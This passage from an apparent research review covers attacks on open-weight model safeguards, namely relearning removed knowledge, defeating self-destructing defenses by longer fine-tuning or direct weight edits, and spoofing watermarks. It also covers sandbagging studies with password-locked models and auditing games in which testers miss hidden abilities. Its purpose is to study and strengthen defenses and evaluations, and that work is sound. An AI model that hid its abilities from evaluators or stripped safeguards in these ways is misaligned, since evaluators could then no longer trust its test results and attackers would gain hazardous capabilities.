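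They also point out that even 2.09 million tokens is only 0.010% of the model's training data. Filtered models recovered after 0.10 million tokens here, while O'Brien and colleagues' withstood 300 million, but the two studies define recovery differently. Here, a model had to predict PubMed text about as well as a small model trained on web pages, which probably requires little more than picking up the vocabulary and style of medical papers. O'Brien and colleagues' models had to answer specific questions, which requires facts. DETER's lead was also smaller on medical questions, where word-level filtering had caught up with it by the end of a longer attack.

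As in Das and Roy's recovery test, the main results include general ability before the attack but not after it. They show how much text the attacker needs, but they don't show what the attacker's model can still do afterward.

### Nothing to recover, and still quick to learn

Rosati and colleagues prove that even if a released model contains no information about a subject, an attacker doesn't necessarily have to teach it everything from the beginning. They measure information as mutual information, which is zero when knowing one thing tells you nothing about another.

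Their example is a model with a single relevant weight. A question X is either +1 or −1, with equal probability, and the correct answer Y is the same number as the question. The model multiplies the question by its weight a, so its answer is aX. The developer releases it with a = 0. It then answers 0 to everything, and its output has zero mutual information with the correct answer. The attacker fine-tunes it to reduce the squared error, which for every question is

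½(a − 1)²

The slope of this curve at a = 0 is −1. Gradient descent moves against the slope, so one step of size 1 takes a from 0 to 1, where the model answers every question correctly.

The result is the same if the developer never trained the model on harmful data, as with perfect filtering. If separate weights handle the model's ordinary tasks, the attack doesn't change them. Both R and K are then exactly 1 after a single step, which is the best possible outcome for the attacker.

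The model lacked the information, but it received the question in a form that one small adjustment could turn into the answer. The same may be partly true of a large model with extensive knowledge of general biology when it is asked about a hazardous topic, although no real subject is this simple. The theorem doesn't settle whether filtering works in practice, but it does show that a developer can't conclude that recovery must be slow just because the information is gone.

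Two models that behave identically can take very different amounts of time to retrain. Part of a language model multiplies two sets of numbers, called queries and keys. If someone doubles the weights that produce the queries and halves those that produce the keys, every product stays the same, and so does the model's output. But a training step of the same size now has a different effect. In one test on a small language model, this kind of rescaling cut the recovery time after unlearning from 280 steps to 25.

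Rosati and colleagues applied the trick to O'Brien and colleagues' published models, training them for 293 steps on WMDP biology questions. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Model | Accuracy on the training questions | Accuracy on unseen questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, then rescaled | 69.3% | 54.0% |

They conclude that filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance after accounting for rescaling. Their results don't fully support that. With rescaling, the gap disappears on the training questions, but a model can memorize those. On unseen questions, rescaling closed about 60% of the gap and left six points, which is hard to interpret with only three runs. An attacker could also rescale the unfiltered model, so the fair comparison is between the fastest version of each. The attack was also short and used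 plain gradient descent on test questions, which is very different from 10,000 steps on scientific papers.

The experiment is more convincing as a criticism of how researchers measure resistance. When Rosati and colleagues also rescaled the unfiltered model in the other direction, it took 225 steps instead of 125 to reach 60% on the training questions, longer than the filtered model's 150. A developer could publish that figure as evidence of a safeguard, although the model retained all its knowledge and an attacker could reverse the change in one pass over the weights. As with Huang and colleagues' definition of watermark robustness, any successful attack gives only an upper limit on the effort an attacker needs.

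### What the attacker brings

Ten passages of harmless text, which anyone can find, were enough to restore knowledge that RMU had removed. If the knowledge was instead filtered out of the training data, the attacker has to find text about the hazardous subject itself. O'Brien and colleagues used a specialist collection of more than 24,000 documents. Someone trained in the field could assemble a substitute much more easily than a beginner, who most needs the model's help.

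An attacker who has the right text may not need to train anything. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only with the abstract of a particular paper. When they put the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking made the models fail even with the abstract, but none of the defenses they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage. They note that a person who can look up the passage could simply read it, so the model may add little. It would add more if the attacker needed help combining many passages, which this test didn't measure.

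**Compute.** O'Brien and colleagues' longest attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, or 34 processor-hours, which would cost $136 at an assumed rental price of $4 an hour. The attacks fell short of recovering the removed knowledge, so recovery by that method would cost more. But even twenty times as much would be only about $2,700, which many individuals could pay. At the same processing speed, DETER's 2.09 million tokens would take about 14 minutes on one processor. Because a large cost ratio can still mean a small absolute cost, a developer should report both.

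These budgets could stop someone who gives up after an afternoon. They would not stop a well-funded group by themselves, so the defender would have to hope that suitable text or expertise is scarce. Some researchers are trying to build models that break down under harmful training, so that trying to restore the removed knowledge would destroy the model.

The drawbacks of restoring removed knowledge matter only if the attacker has to start from the protected model. If the developer has already published the original weights, removing knowledge from a later copy doesn't keep it from attackers, because they can use the original. Filtering the training data from the start avoids this problem, because the developer never has to create an unfiltered version. But if the developer later finds that the filter missed something, they have to pay for a whole training run again.

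Attackers who never hold the weights are in a weaker position. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model that stays on the company's computers, and *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) studies how to keep knowledge out of such a model. Fine-tuning weakened the paper's unlearning method too, but the method produces a fixed change to the weights, which the company can store and apply again after each customer's training. The stored change often still worked on the fine-tuned model, and worked better than the changes from other methods. A customer who paid for a relearning attack could therefore get back a model from which the company had removed the knowledge again.

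## Can a model be made to fail when it is trained for harm?

Light fine-tuning by itself does little damage to a model's abilities, so some researchers have tried to design models that become useless for everything if someone trains them for harm. These defenses mostly worked in the researchers' own tests. Other researchers have since defeated two of them, producing harmful models that kept most of their ability. One attack trained the model for longer, and the other used no training.

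### From self-destructing models to immunization

*Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) proposed training a public model so that an attacker would rather start from scratch than adapt it to a harmful task. The defense could increase the number of examples or the amount of computing the attacker needs. The method simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusts the model so that this fine-tuning makes little progress. The resulting model still works, despite the name, but is a poor starting point for that one task. In a small experiment, the method largely kept an early type of language model from learning to identify people's gender, but the model could still classify their professions.

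*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) sets out what such a defense would have to achieve. The developer chooses a harmfulness measure f and a highest acceptable value φ, for example the score of the original model before any attack. If M_t is the model after t steps of harmful training, the main condition, resistance, is

f(M_t) ≤ φ

Resistance is strong if this holds for every t, however long the attacker trains, and weak if it holds for a limited number of steps, which the developer tries to make larger than the attacker can run.

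The other conditions limit what the defense may cost and what it may assume:

- **Stability:** before any attack, the protected model does about as well on harmless tasks as the unprotected one.
- **Generalization:** the defense works against harmful examples that the developer did not have, either from the same kind of harm or, in a harder version, from a different kind.
- **Trainability:** ordinary users can still fine-tune the model for harmless tasks in about the same number of steps. This is optional, but without it, ordinary users would have a reason to remove the defense.

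None of these conditions concerns the attacked model's general ability. A model that writes gibberish satisfies resistance because gibberish isn't harmful. If the model gives harmful answers, it fails, even if the attack has made it useless for everything else. Later defenses use a looser standard, under which a high harmfulness score is acceptable as long as the model has become useless.

### Setting harmful training against general ability

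Wang and colleagues call their defense SEAM. The developer trains the model to minimize a sum of three terms:

L = L_ul + α·L_up + β·L_sd

L_sd, the self-destructive term, is the cosine similarity between two gradients. A gradient is the direction in which changing the weights would increase the model's error fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. Let g_a be the gradient for harmful answers and g_b the gradient for ordinary tasks. An attacker who trains on harmful answers with learning rate η, which sets the size of each update, changes the error on ordinary tasks by approximately

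−η · ‖g_a‖ · ‖g_b‖ · cos(g_a, g_b)

where ‖g‖ is a gradient's length. If the cosine is negative, the error on ordinary tasks rises. With invented values of η = 0.1, both lengths equal to 1 and a cosine of −0.5, each step adds 0.05 to that error. Minimizing L_sd pushes the cosine toward −1.

L_ul, the unlearning term, makes the model worse at producing harmful answers, so the attacker needs more steps to bring them back, and each step does more damage. L_up keeps the model usable by training it to refuse the same harmful requests. When Wang and colleagues left out L_up, the model performed close to chance before anyone attacked it. Without L_sd, attacks had little effect on general accuracy, so L_sd causes the collapse.

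The defense was tested on Llama-2-7B by fine-tuning the model on 1,000 harmful examples for 250 steps. Harmfulness is the average score from a classifier that rates the model's answers to harmful requests. Accuracy is the average score on four multiple-choice tests, where random guessing would get roughly 25%. The results after an attack are averages over 20 runs.

| Attacker's learning rate | Undefended: harmfulness | Undefended: accuracy | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: accuracy |
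|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.0% | 51.6% | 5.0% | 50.8% |
| 0.00002 | 47.3% | 51.7% | 2.6% | 47.9% |
| 0.00005 | 77.5% | 50.6% | 3.1% | 42.7% |
| 0.00008 | 80.4% | 49.7% | 5.5% | 39.3% |
| 0.0001 | 78.8% | 49.8% | 0.2% | 25.8% |
| 0.0002 | 79.5% | 50.2% | 0.0% | 26.6% |

When the protected model collapses, it writes strings of unconnected words. The undefended model kept its accuracy at every learning rate, so the attack alone doesn't explain the collapse.

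Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness is above 10% and its accuracy is above 30%. None of their main attacks on Llama-2-7B met both conditions, but three other results in the paper did. One attack used kinds of harm missing from the defense's training data, and left harmfulness at 11.7% and accuracy at 49.7%. The other two were on newer models: Llama-3.1-8B ended at 12.6% and 35.5%, and Llama-3.2-3B at 17.5% and 40.4%. These are small failures, since the same attacks brought the undefended versions of the newer models to about 78% harmfulness. But they show that an attacker can make a defended model somewhat harmful without making it useless.

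The protected Llama-2-7B could still be fine-tuned for harmless tasks. After training on each task, it scored 94.4% at judging whether film reviews were positive (94.0% without the defense) and 17.3% on grade-school math (18.8% without). The defense was less stable on Llama-3.1-8B, where it lowered accuracy from 61.5% to 55.2% before any attack.

The paper also tests the defense against attackers who adapt to it. When 20% of the fine-tuning examples were harmful and the rest harmless, harmfulness reached 9.5%, compared with 76.6% for the undefended model. Accuracy stayed at 50.8%, so the model resisted without collapsing. Very long training at low learning rates eventually destroyed the model.

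### The collapse trap

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *CTRAP* that removing only harmful knowledge can't stop an attacker, because the model keeps its general ability to learn. It can learn the behavior the attacker wants from new examples, without the deleted knowledge. They fine-tuned two unlearned versions of Llama-2-7B on 500 harmful examples. Unlearning slowed the attack at first, but after about 400 steps the models' errors on harmful text had fallen to roughly those of an undefended model.

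This explanation is plausible for tasks such as writing fake news, which depend mostly on general skill, but it is less certain for specialist knowledge. The experiment can't distinguish fast learning from incomplete removal, and Łucki and colleagues found that supposedly removed knowledge was often still in the model.

Yi and colleagues' alternative is to make the model lose everything when someone trains it for harm. Their Collapse Trap, or CTRAP, chooses the weights θ that minimize

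ℓ(θ; safety data) + λ·ℓ_collapse(θ′), where θ′ = θ − α·∇ℓ(θ; harmful data)

The first term is ordinary safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. For the second, the program computes θ′, the weights the model would have after one harmful training step of size α. The collapse loss ℓ_collapse measures how far the model with those weights is from answering every ordinary conversation with the word "error" repeated. It is the average of −log p("error") over the positions in those conversations, so it is lowest when the model always predicts that word. λ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. The developer releases θ, which behaves normally, but one step of harmful training would move it closer to collapse.

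The table shows the share of answers that an automatic judge classed as harmful after fine-tuning on purely harmful data.

| Model | 300 examples: undefended | 300 examples: CTRAP | 500 examples: undefended | 500 examples: CTRAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 43.8% | 2.5% | 65.5% | 11.3% |
| Llama2-7B | 36.4% | 2.7% | 52.6% | 30.7% |
| Qwen2-7B | 21.7% | 2.1% | 36.7% | 1.6% |

On Llama2-7B, the score rises from 2.7% to 30.7% when the attacker trains on 500 examples instead of 300. A fully collapsed model would repeat "error" and should score close to zero, so the trap probably had not disabled the model trained on 500 examples. Yi and colleagues show sample answers that repeat "error", but they don't report general accuracy after an attack, which is the most important measurement for their argument.

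CTRAP had little effect on harmless fine-tuning. Averaged over the three models, accuracy on film reviews was 93.7% with the defense and 93.0% without it, and accuracy on grade-school math was 40.7% in both cases. But the trap is sensitive to its settings. In a test with 100 harmful examples, reducing the simulated step size α from 0.1 to 0.01 raised harmfulness from 2.2% to 12.2%, close to the 13.0% of an undefended Llama2-7B. The developer has to guess a suitable α before release, without knowing what step size an attacker will use.

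### When the attacker keeps training

Both defenses shape how the model behaves near the weights that the developer releases. An attacker who trains the model for long enough moves it far from those weights, where the gradients may no longer oppose each other. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters by applying six defenses, including CTRAP, to four open models. They fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for 3,375 steps, at three learning rates. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release.

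The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how useful the answers would be for the harmful request. On Zephyr-7B protected with CTRAP, harmful training at the highest learning rate raised the score from 0.028 to 0.521, while accuracy on ordinary multiple-choice questions fell from 57.4% to 50.1%. The model kept about 87% of its accuracy, so the trap reduced its accuracy without making it collapse. On Llama-3.1-8B at the same learning rate, all six protected models ended with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model ended at 0.528.

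These attacks were much larger than those in Yi and colleagues' tests, which used at most 500 harmful examples. Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack only once. They also had to train the protected models themselves, so their version of CTRAP may be weaker than the original, although they used Yi and colleagues' code. But an attacker who has the weights would not find it hard to use 9,000 examples from a public collection.

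The clearest reported collapse came from VAA, a defense meant to make refusals survive fine-tuning rather than to make the model collapse. On Qwen3-8B, accuracy under VAA fell from 45.5% to 25.5%, and harmfulness peaked at 0.363 before dropping to 0.241. On Zephyr, VAA kept harmfulness below 0.07 throughout, but the defended model started with much lower accuracy than the undefended one (42.5%, compared with 66.4%).

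Harmfulness and ability can fall together, so a test that reports only the most harmful result may describe a model nobody would want. *TamperBench* (2026), a set of tests for tampering with open models, therefore also reports harmfulness for attacks that lower the model's score on a general knowledge test by at most 10% or 20%. Without such a limit, the most harmful attack sometimes ruined the model, and in one case Qwen3-8B lost about 41 percentage points. The limit restricts the test to attacks that a value-preserving adversary would accept, and a self-destructing defense should have to pass this version.

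### Getting past SEAM

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested SEAM, which Zloczower and colleagues did not, in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. They edited the weights of a protected Llama-3.1-8B directly, without any fine-tuning. The share of harmful requests it answered rose from 2% to 73%, where a request counts as answered if any of 96 versions of the edit worked. A single version, chosen in advance, succeeded on 58%. In a separate test of general knowledge, one such edit lowered accuracy only from 63.0% to 61.5%.

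SEAM's trap is triggered by training on harmful examples, which this attack doesn't use. The model still contained the harmful knowledge, and only its tendency to refuse kept users from getting it. Wang and colleagues report the same weakness in their own paper, where a similar edit succeeded on 98% of requests with SEAM and 99% without it. Training the model on more varied refusals reduced the success rate to 36%.

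Kuo and colleagues also fine-tuned protected models on a mixture that was 10% harmful and 90% harmless. The attack succeeded on 73.4% of requests with SEAM and 76.6% with no defense. SEAM did far worse here than in Wang and colleagues' mixed-data test, but the two tests used different models and different measures of harm. Kuo and colleagues had also trained SEAM on a different collection of harmful conversations from the one they used in the attack, so the defense may have failed to generalize. They don't report general accuracy after this attack, so it's unclear whether the model was still good at anything else.

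### A ruined copy costs the attacker little

Wang and colleagues tried to repair a collapsed Llama-2-7B by fine-tuning it for 50 passes over 10,000 examples, which were harmless, harmful or a mixture. Accuracy rose from 24.5% to at most 25.8%, about half the original level. They suggest that a full repair might require as many resources as training a model from scratch.

An attacker who downloaded the weights still has the original file, so they can delete the ruined copy and start again with different settings instead of repairing it. A collapse wastes only the failed attempt, which was 250 training steps in Wang and colleagues' main tests. To deter this attacker, the defense has to hold under every setting they might try. It could work better for the paid fine-tuning services that Yi and colleagues had in mind, where each attempt costs money and the company can see the data.

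A collapse is also easy to notice, since an attacker who sees the word "error" repeated knows that the attempt failed. *Fool's Gold* (2026) studies a defense that hides the failure. Once an attacker removes the safeguards, the model gives plausible answers with dangerous details wrong. As with the jailbroken models that got math problems wrong, a beginner might not notice. Fine-tuning on correct, harmless examples to repair the answers reduced the fatal errors, often by replacing a wrong value with a vague statement or nothing at all. Even with ten times as much repair training, such errors were about twice as common as in an attacked model that never had the defense. The repair also lowered accuracy on questions about laboratory procedures, from 41.0% to 35.9%. These results come from one model and one method of repair, and an expert who can check the answers would be harder to fool.

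## Does a capability test show everything a model can do?

A later attacker may prompt, retrain or alter a model, so a tester has to try these things first. Every change has to leave intact the ability that the test measures, which is the same constraint that a value-preserving adversary faces. An attacker who ruins a copy of the model can delete it and start again, but a tester who ruins one without noticing may report that the model is harmless.

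A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability, that it has the ability but doesn't show it, or that the test destroyed the ability. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) trained an honest model with three methods meant to bring out hidden abilities. Its success rate on hard problems fell from 71% to between 24% and 32%. A tester who saw only the later scores could have concluded that the model had never been good at the task.

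### Hidden abilities and absent ones

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, distinguish between exhibiting an ability and possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it gives good answers to typical questions. It possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt would get it to give good answers, and a prompt is reasonable if it doesn't supply the ability itself. For example, a tester checking whether a model can translate French words may ask it to imitate a professional translator, but may not paste a French-English dictionary into the prompt. If a suitable prompt exists but the tester doesn't know it, the ability stays hidden.

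Under this definition, it is difficult to show that a model lacks an ability, because testers may not have tried the right prompt. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that fine-tuning can either bring out an ability the model already had or teach it a new one, and that the model's score before fine-tuning may be the same in both cases. The difference affects how much data and computing power an attacker needs, since bringing out an existing ability may take very little of either.

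Sometimes an ability stays hidden only because the tester's prompt was poor. Sandbagging, where a model conceals what it can do, is more worrying. Taylor and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. A dishonest developer could train a model to fail tests, a shallow attempt at unlearning could cause it by accident, or a future model could do it for strategic reasons.

To study hidden abilities, researchers need models whose real ability they can check. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore introduced password-locked models. They trained a strong model to answer as well as it could when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Researchers can measure the full ability with the password, then test how much of it a method recovers without the password. As with relearning attacks, the result is a recovered share, which here is the fraction of the gap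 between the locked and password scores that the method closes.

On tasks with long written answers, such as programming, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single letter gives the model much less to learn from. Locked models trained on a weaker model's demonstrations ended up better than that model, but often far below the scores they reached with the password, however many demonstrations they saw. Someone testing a model that outperforms every available expert would have the same problem.

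A tester who has no demonstrations but can recognize correct answers can train the model by rewarding them. This recovered most of the hidden programming ability. It worked much less well in mathematics when the locked model was imitating a very weak one, because this training can only reinforce correct answers that the model produces.

### From a lower bound to a safety claim

Let s(m) be the model's score under elicitation method m. The tester tries a set of methods T, and attackers can choose from a set A. If attackers can do everything the tester did, then

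highest s(m) in T ≤ highest s(m) in A

An elicitation result is therefore a lower bound on the score attackers can get from the model, because trying another method may raise the tester's best score but can't lower it.

Developers usually want to claim the opposite, that no attacker will get much more than the tester did:

highest s(m) in A ≤ highest s(m) in T + δ

Here δ is a margin that the developer allows for methods nobody tried. The test result can't establish this inequality without assuming that the tester is nearly as good at bringing out the ability as the best future attacker will be. That attacker may have more time, and techniques or tools developed after the test.

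The assumption is more plausible if the tester has more power than the attacker. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compare this to designing a building for several times its expected load. For example, if outsiders can only send prompts, the tester should also try changing the model's weights and activations.

They checked this on 65 versions of one small model, Llama-3-8B, that had been trained to unlearn hazardous biology. The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of five prompt attacks on 64 versions. The UK AI Security Institute then contributed a prompt attack that most of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 versions. On the other five, the prompt attack got more out of the model than fine-tuning did. Nearly all the versions were successive snapshots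 from eight unlearning runs, so 60 out of 65 is weaker evidence than it would be for 65 unrelated models.

The extra margin also disappears once a developer publishes the weights, because attackers can then fine-tune the model too, perhaps with better data than the tester had.

### Testers against a team that hides abilities

Taylor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic ran a contest to see whether testers could catch sandbagging. A red team of three or four people prepared five models for each game, some of them password-locked. A blue team of similar size had to work out which models were underperforming, and on which tests, without knowing how the red team had made the models.

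The teams used ten models, five in a practice game and five in the final. In the practice game, the blue team caught one of the two sandbagging models, moderately suspected the other and accused none of the honest ones.

For the final, the red team trained two 70-billion-parameter models, Cedar and Oak, to imitate a model with 8 billion parameters. Cedar underperformed on many tests, while Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises. The other three models were not trained to underperform, but the red team had given two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages, to attract suspicion.

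At first, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. It read their answers, tried different prompts and used probes, simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's activations. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It accused all three honest models and judged only Cedar, one of the two dishonest models, fit to deploy. One of the accused, Yew, was a copy of the small model the team used as its trusted reference, padded with layers that did nothing. The team expected a larger model to do better, so it mistook Yew's ordinary mistakes for deliberate ones.

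The probes had shown signs of deception in Cedar, but they also reacted to double negatives, and the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Fine-tuning Cedar on one correct demonstration raised its scores above those it got with the password, revealing that it had been underperforming. Even so, the team classified only two of the five models correctly. It ran out of time before training Oak on the hacking exercises. When the researchers did this after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points.

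Oak's password raised the same score by only 13 points, so more than half of the gain came from something other than removing the lock. Honest models also improved, one by 10 points on difficult science questions. A large gain after training therefore doesn't prove that a model was hiding anything.

Such a gain belongs in a risk estimate if attackers will be able to fine-tune the model, because they can then obtain Oak's full 35 points, whatever the cause. But some gains come only from how the test is set up. Several models became nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe after one demonstration, because the computer opponent always played the same way and the models could copy the winning moves.

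Other methods did worse. Prompts sometimes helped honest models more than they helped Cedar. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests brought out no hidden ability and lowered most scores. Training on a different test helped with Cedar, which underperformed broadly, but almost never with Oak. A tester therefore can't assume that bringing out one hidden ability has brought out the others.

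Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on the tasks they are testing, whether or not they suspect sandbagging. Developers then don't have to decide which models are sandbagging, but they need a correct demonstration for each task.

### Setting activations to their honest value

Instead of fine-tuning a model, which changes its weights, a tester can leave the weights alone and use steering, which adds a fixed amount to the model's activations in a chosen direction. Activations are the numbers that pass through the network as it works on a question. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues found that steering failed to bring out hidden abilities, while fine-tuning succeeded.

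Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, got a different result by setting a value instead of adding to it. They compare a model's average activations when it answers honestly with those when it sandbags. The difference gives a direction v, scaled to length 1. If h is the activation at some layer and t* is its usual position along v when the model is honest, the change is

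h → h − (hᵀv)v + t*v

The middle term removes the activation's current position along v, and the last term adds the honest one. The rest of the activation stays the same.

In one small model, the value was −28 when locked and +68 when unlocked. The hidden ability returned abruptly once the value was about 61% of the way across, at roughly +31. Setting the value to zero, as some earlier methods do, falls short of that threshold and recovered only 34% of the gap on average. Adding a fixed amount can also fall short, which probably explains the earlier failure.

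Le and colleagues tested eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Their method recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between the locked and password scores, and fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103%. Random changes to the weights recovered at most 3%.

Changing too many layers can damage the ability. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, changing five well-chosen layers recovered all of it, but changing about 23 in the same way recovered only 45%.

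The method needs examples of honest behavior, and in these tests they came from using the password. A real tester who had the password wouldn't need the method. Two to five pairs of honest and sandbagged answers are enough, and they can come from a harmless subject. Pairs from school science recovered about 90% of hidden knowledge about hazardous subjects, but when Le and colleagues didn't use the password, they recovered only about 28%. Recovery also depends on how the model came to sandbag. A direction taken from a model prompted to underperform recovered almost nothing from a model locked by training.

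The method failed on circuit-broken models, which are password-locked models trained further to scramble their internal processing whenever the password is missing. On a version Le and colleagues built, their method recovered none of the gap and fine-tuning recovered at most 19%. On a version Hofstätter and colleagues released, the method seemed to recover 89% when scored only on which answer letter the model ranked highest. But much of the model's text was incoherent, and counting only coherent answers reduced the figure to 35%. An answer-letter score can therefore exaggerate how useful the recovered ability would be to someone who wants written help.

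### Different methods, different verdicts

*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compared elicitation methods on four locked versions of Mistral, an open model. Two came from the base model, which was trained only to continue text, and two from the instruct model, which was also trained to follow instructions.

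Two of the methods change only the text given to the model. The tester can put five correctly answered questions in the prompt, or prefill the answer by writing its opening words and letting the model continue. Noise injection makes small random changes to all the weights, in the hope of disrupting the sandbagging before the ability itself. Full fine-tuning can also change all the weights, while LoRA takes less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights.

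The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The last three rows are averages over five runs.

| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilled answer | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Five worked examples | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Noise injection | 15.6% | 15.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
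| Full fine-tuning | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |

Suppose a developer adds strong safeguards to any model that scores at least 50%. On the password-locked base model, a tester who used five worked examples would report 57.8%, so the developer would add the safeguards. A tester who used only LoRA would report 39.2%, and one who used only noise would report 15.6%. Given either of these lower scores, the developer would release the same model without the safeguards.

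A tester might conclude from this model that worked examples are the best method and use only them on the next one. On the circuit-broken base model, worked examples give 26.8%, about the same as guessing on four-option questions, so the tester would probably report that the ability was absent. Full fine-tuning gives 58.4% on the same model. But a tester who used only full fine-tuning would badly underestimate the password-locked model, which scores 28.2% with that method.

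Prefilling the answer works well on both base models, but on the circuit-broken instruct model it gives only 25.4%, compared with 34.0% for LoRA. Niyigaba and colleagues' own method, which trains small adjustments to selected parts of the network, reached 39.2%. The comparison doesn't include scores with the password, so the model may be able to do much better. A tester should therefore at least try several methods on every model and report the highest score. Zhu and colleagues did this with ten ways of asking questions when they measured the loss of accuracy under jailbreaks.

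Running each method once isn't enough either. On the password-locked base model, the LoRA results varied by about 12 points around their average, and the full fine-tuning results by about 17.

The poor results for fine-tuning seem to conflict with those of Taylor and colleagues, who needed only one demonstration. The number and type of demonstrations may explain the difference. Niyigaba and colleagues used four demonstrations in their main tests, which were on multiple-choice questions. Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred for questions of that kind. The single demonstration that Taylor and colleagues used was a complete written solution. If this explanation is right, an attacker with more or fuller demonstrations could get more from the password-locked models than the fine-tuning rows suggest.

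Noise injection has a mixed record. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) reported that it raised the scores of models prompted to underperform and of two password-locked models. In Taylor and colleagues' later tests, the best noise level raised scores by about 9% on average on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 4% on tasks where they performed normally. That difference was too small to identify a sandbagging model reliably.

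A score of 0.0% should worry a tester, because a model that knew nothing but tried to answer would get about 25% by guessing. A score far below that suggests that the model is either avoiding the correct answers, which requires some knowledge of them, or no longer giving valid answers. Neither case shows that the model lacks the ability.

### Are locked models easy cases?

Taylor and colleagues caution that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag for reasons of their own. Developers train a locked model to follow a simple rule and to perform well as soon as that rule is satisfied. Greenblatt and colleagues suspect that this makes the strong performance easier to recover. In their small experiment, models that had learned the lock from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked by later fine-tuning.

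Finke and colleagues likewise found that hidden abilities were far easier to elicit from ordinary password-locked models than from a test model built to resist elicitation.

A model that sandbags strategically could also adapt its behavior to the elicitation. Taylor and colleagues suggest that it might perform well whenever it recognizes training and keep underperforming elsewhere. It might also fail so consistently that a tester who rewards correct answers never finds one to reward. But such a model may have to reason about when to underperform, and a tester who can read its reasoning might notice. Password-locked models don't need to reason about this, because training has already built in the rule for when to underperform, so a tester can't catch them this way.

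In a somewhat more natural setup, Le and colleagues rewarded models for answering wrongly when the prompt suggested a test, without giving them a password or wrong answers to copy. Their method recovered 95% to 101% of the hidden ability in three model families when the models only had to choose an answer. But when one model wrote free-form answers, the method failed in three of four usable runs to recover the ability without spoiling the text.

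## Which attackers need little value, or can get it elsewhere?

A tester has to get a model's best performance, but some attackers don't need it. Someone who wants to embarrass a model's developer may need only a false or offensive text, and a spammer may need only a mediocre one. Other attackers want good output but can get it from another model. Making one model's output less useful does little to deter any of these attackers.

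### Changing the text and keeping the watermark

Someone who wants to blame a company for a false statement needs to keep the watermark, unlike the student, who wants to remove it. Pang, Hu and colleagues call this piggyback spoofing in *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* (2024). The attacker asks a watermarked model for a text, changes a few words to make it false or offensive, and presents the result as the model's own work. This takes a single request and no knowledge of the key.

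In one of their examples, a watermarked passage correctly describes Alan Turing as a British scientist born in 1912. The edited version, which describes him as an American born in 1950 and known for his work in musicology, has the same z-score of 5.98.

The attack works because developers build watermarks to survive small edits. If half the vocabulary is green and a 200-token text has 142 green tokens, its z-score is about 5.9. Each change can affect two tokens in the green-list scheme, so two changes can remove at most four green tokens. The z-score would still be about 5.4, well above the threshold of 4.

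Pang and colleagues define robustness by how many edits a watermark withstands, regardless of how those edits change the text's meaning. A watermark that withstands more edits is harder for a student to remove, but it also lets a forger change more words without losing the watermark.

To test the attack, the researchers had GPT-4 change fewer than three words in each watermarked text to make it inaccurate or reverse its meaning. The detector still found the watermark in 94.17% of the results. The researchers read 100 of them and judged 92 to be both fluent and inaccurate. They also inserted offensive words at random positions. For all three watermarks they tried, the insertions in the median text had to exceed 20% of its length before the detector missed the watermark. An attacker could present such a text as the output of a company's model, even if it has little other use.

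The equal-quality rule doesn't help here, because it doesn't require the watermark to disappear when an edit makes the text worse. A detector that met such a requirement would have to identify 1950 as the wrong year.

If a developer added a digital signature, the student could remove it by changing one word, since any change to the text invalidates it. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines a robust watermark with a fragile one. The robust mark depends only on neighboring tokens, while the fragile mark depends on all the text so far, so one changed word disrupts the fragile mark from that point to the end. The text is intact if the detector finds both marks, and altered if it finds only the robust one.

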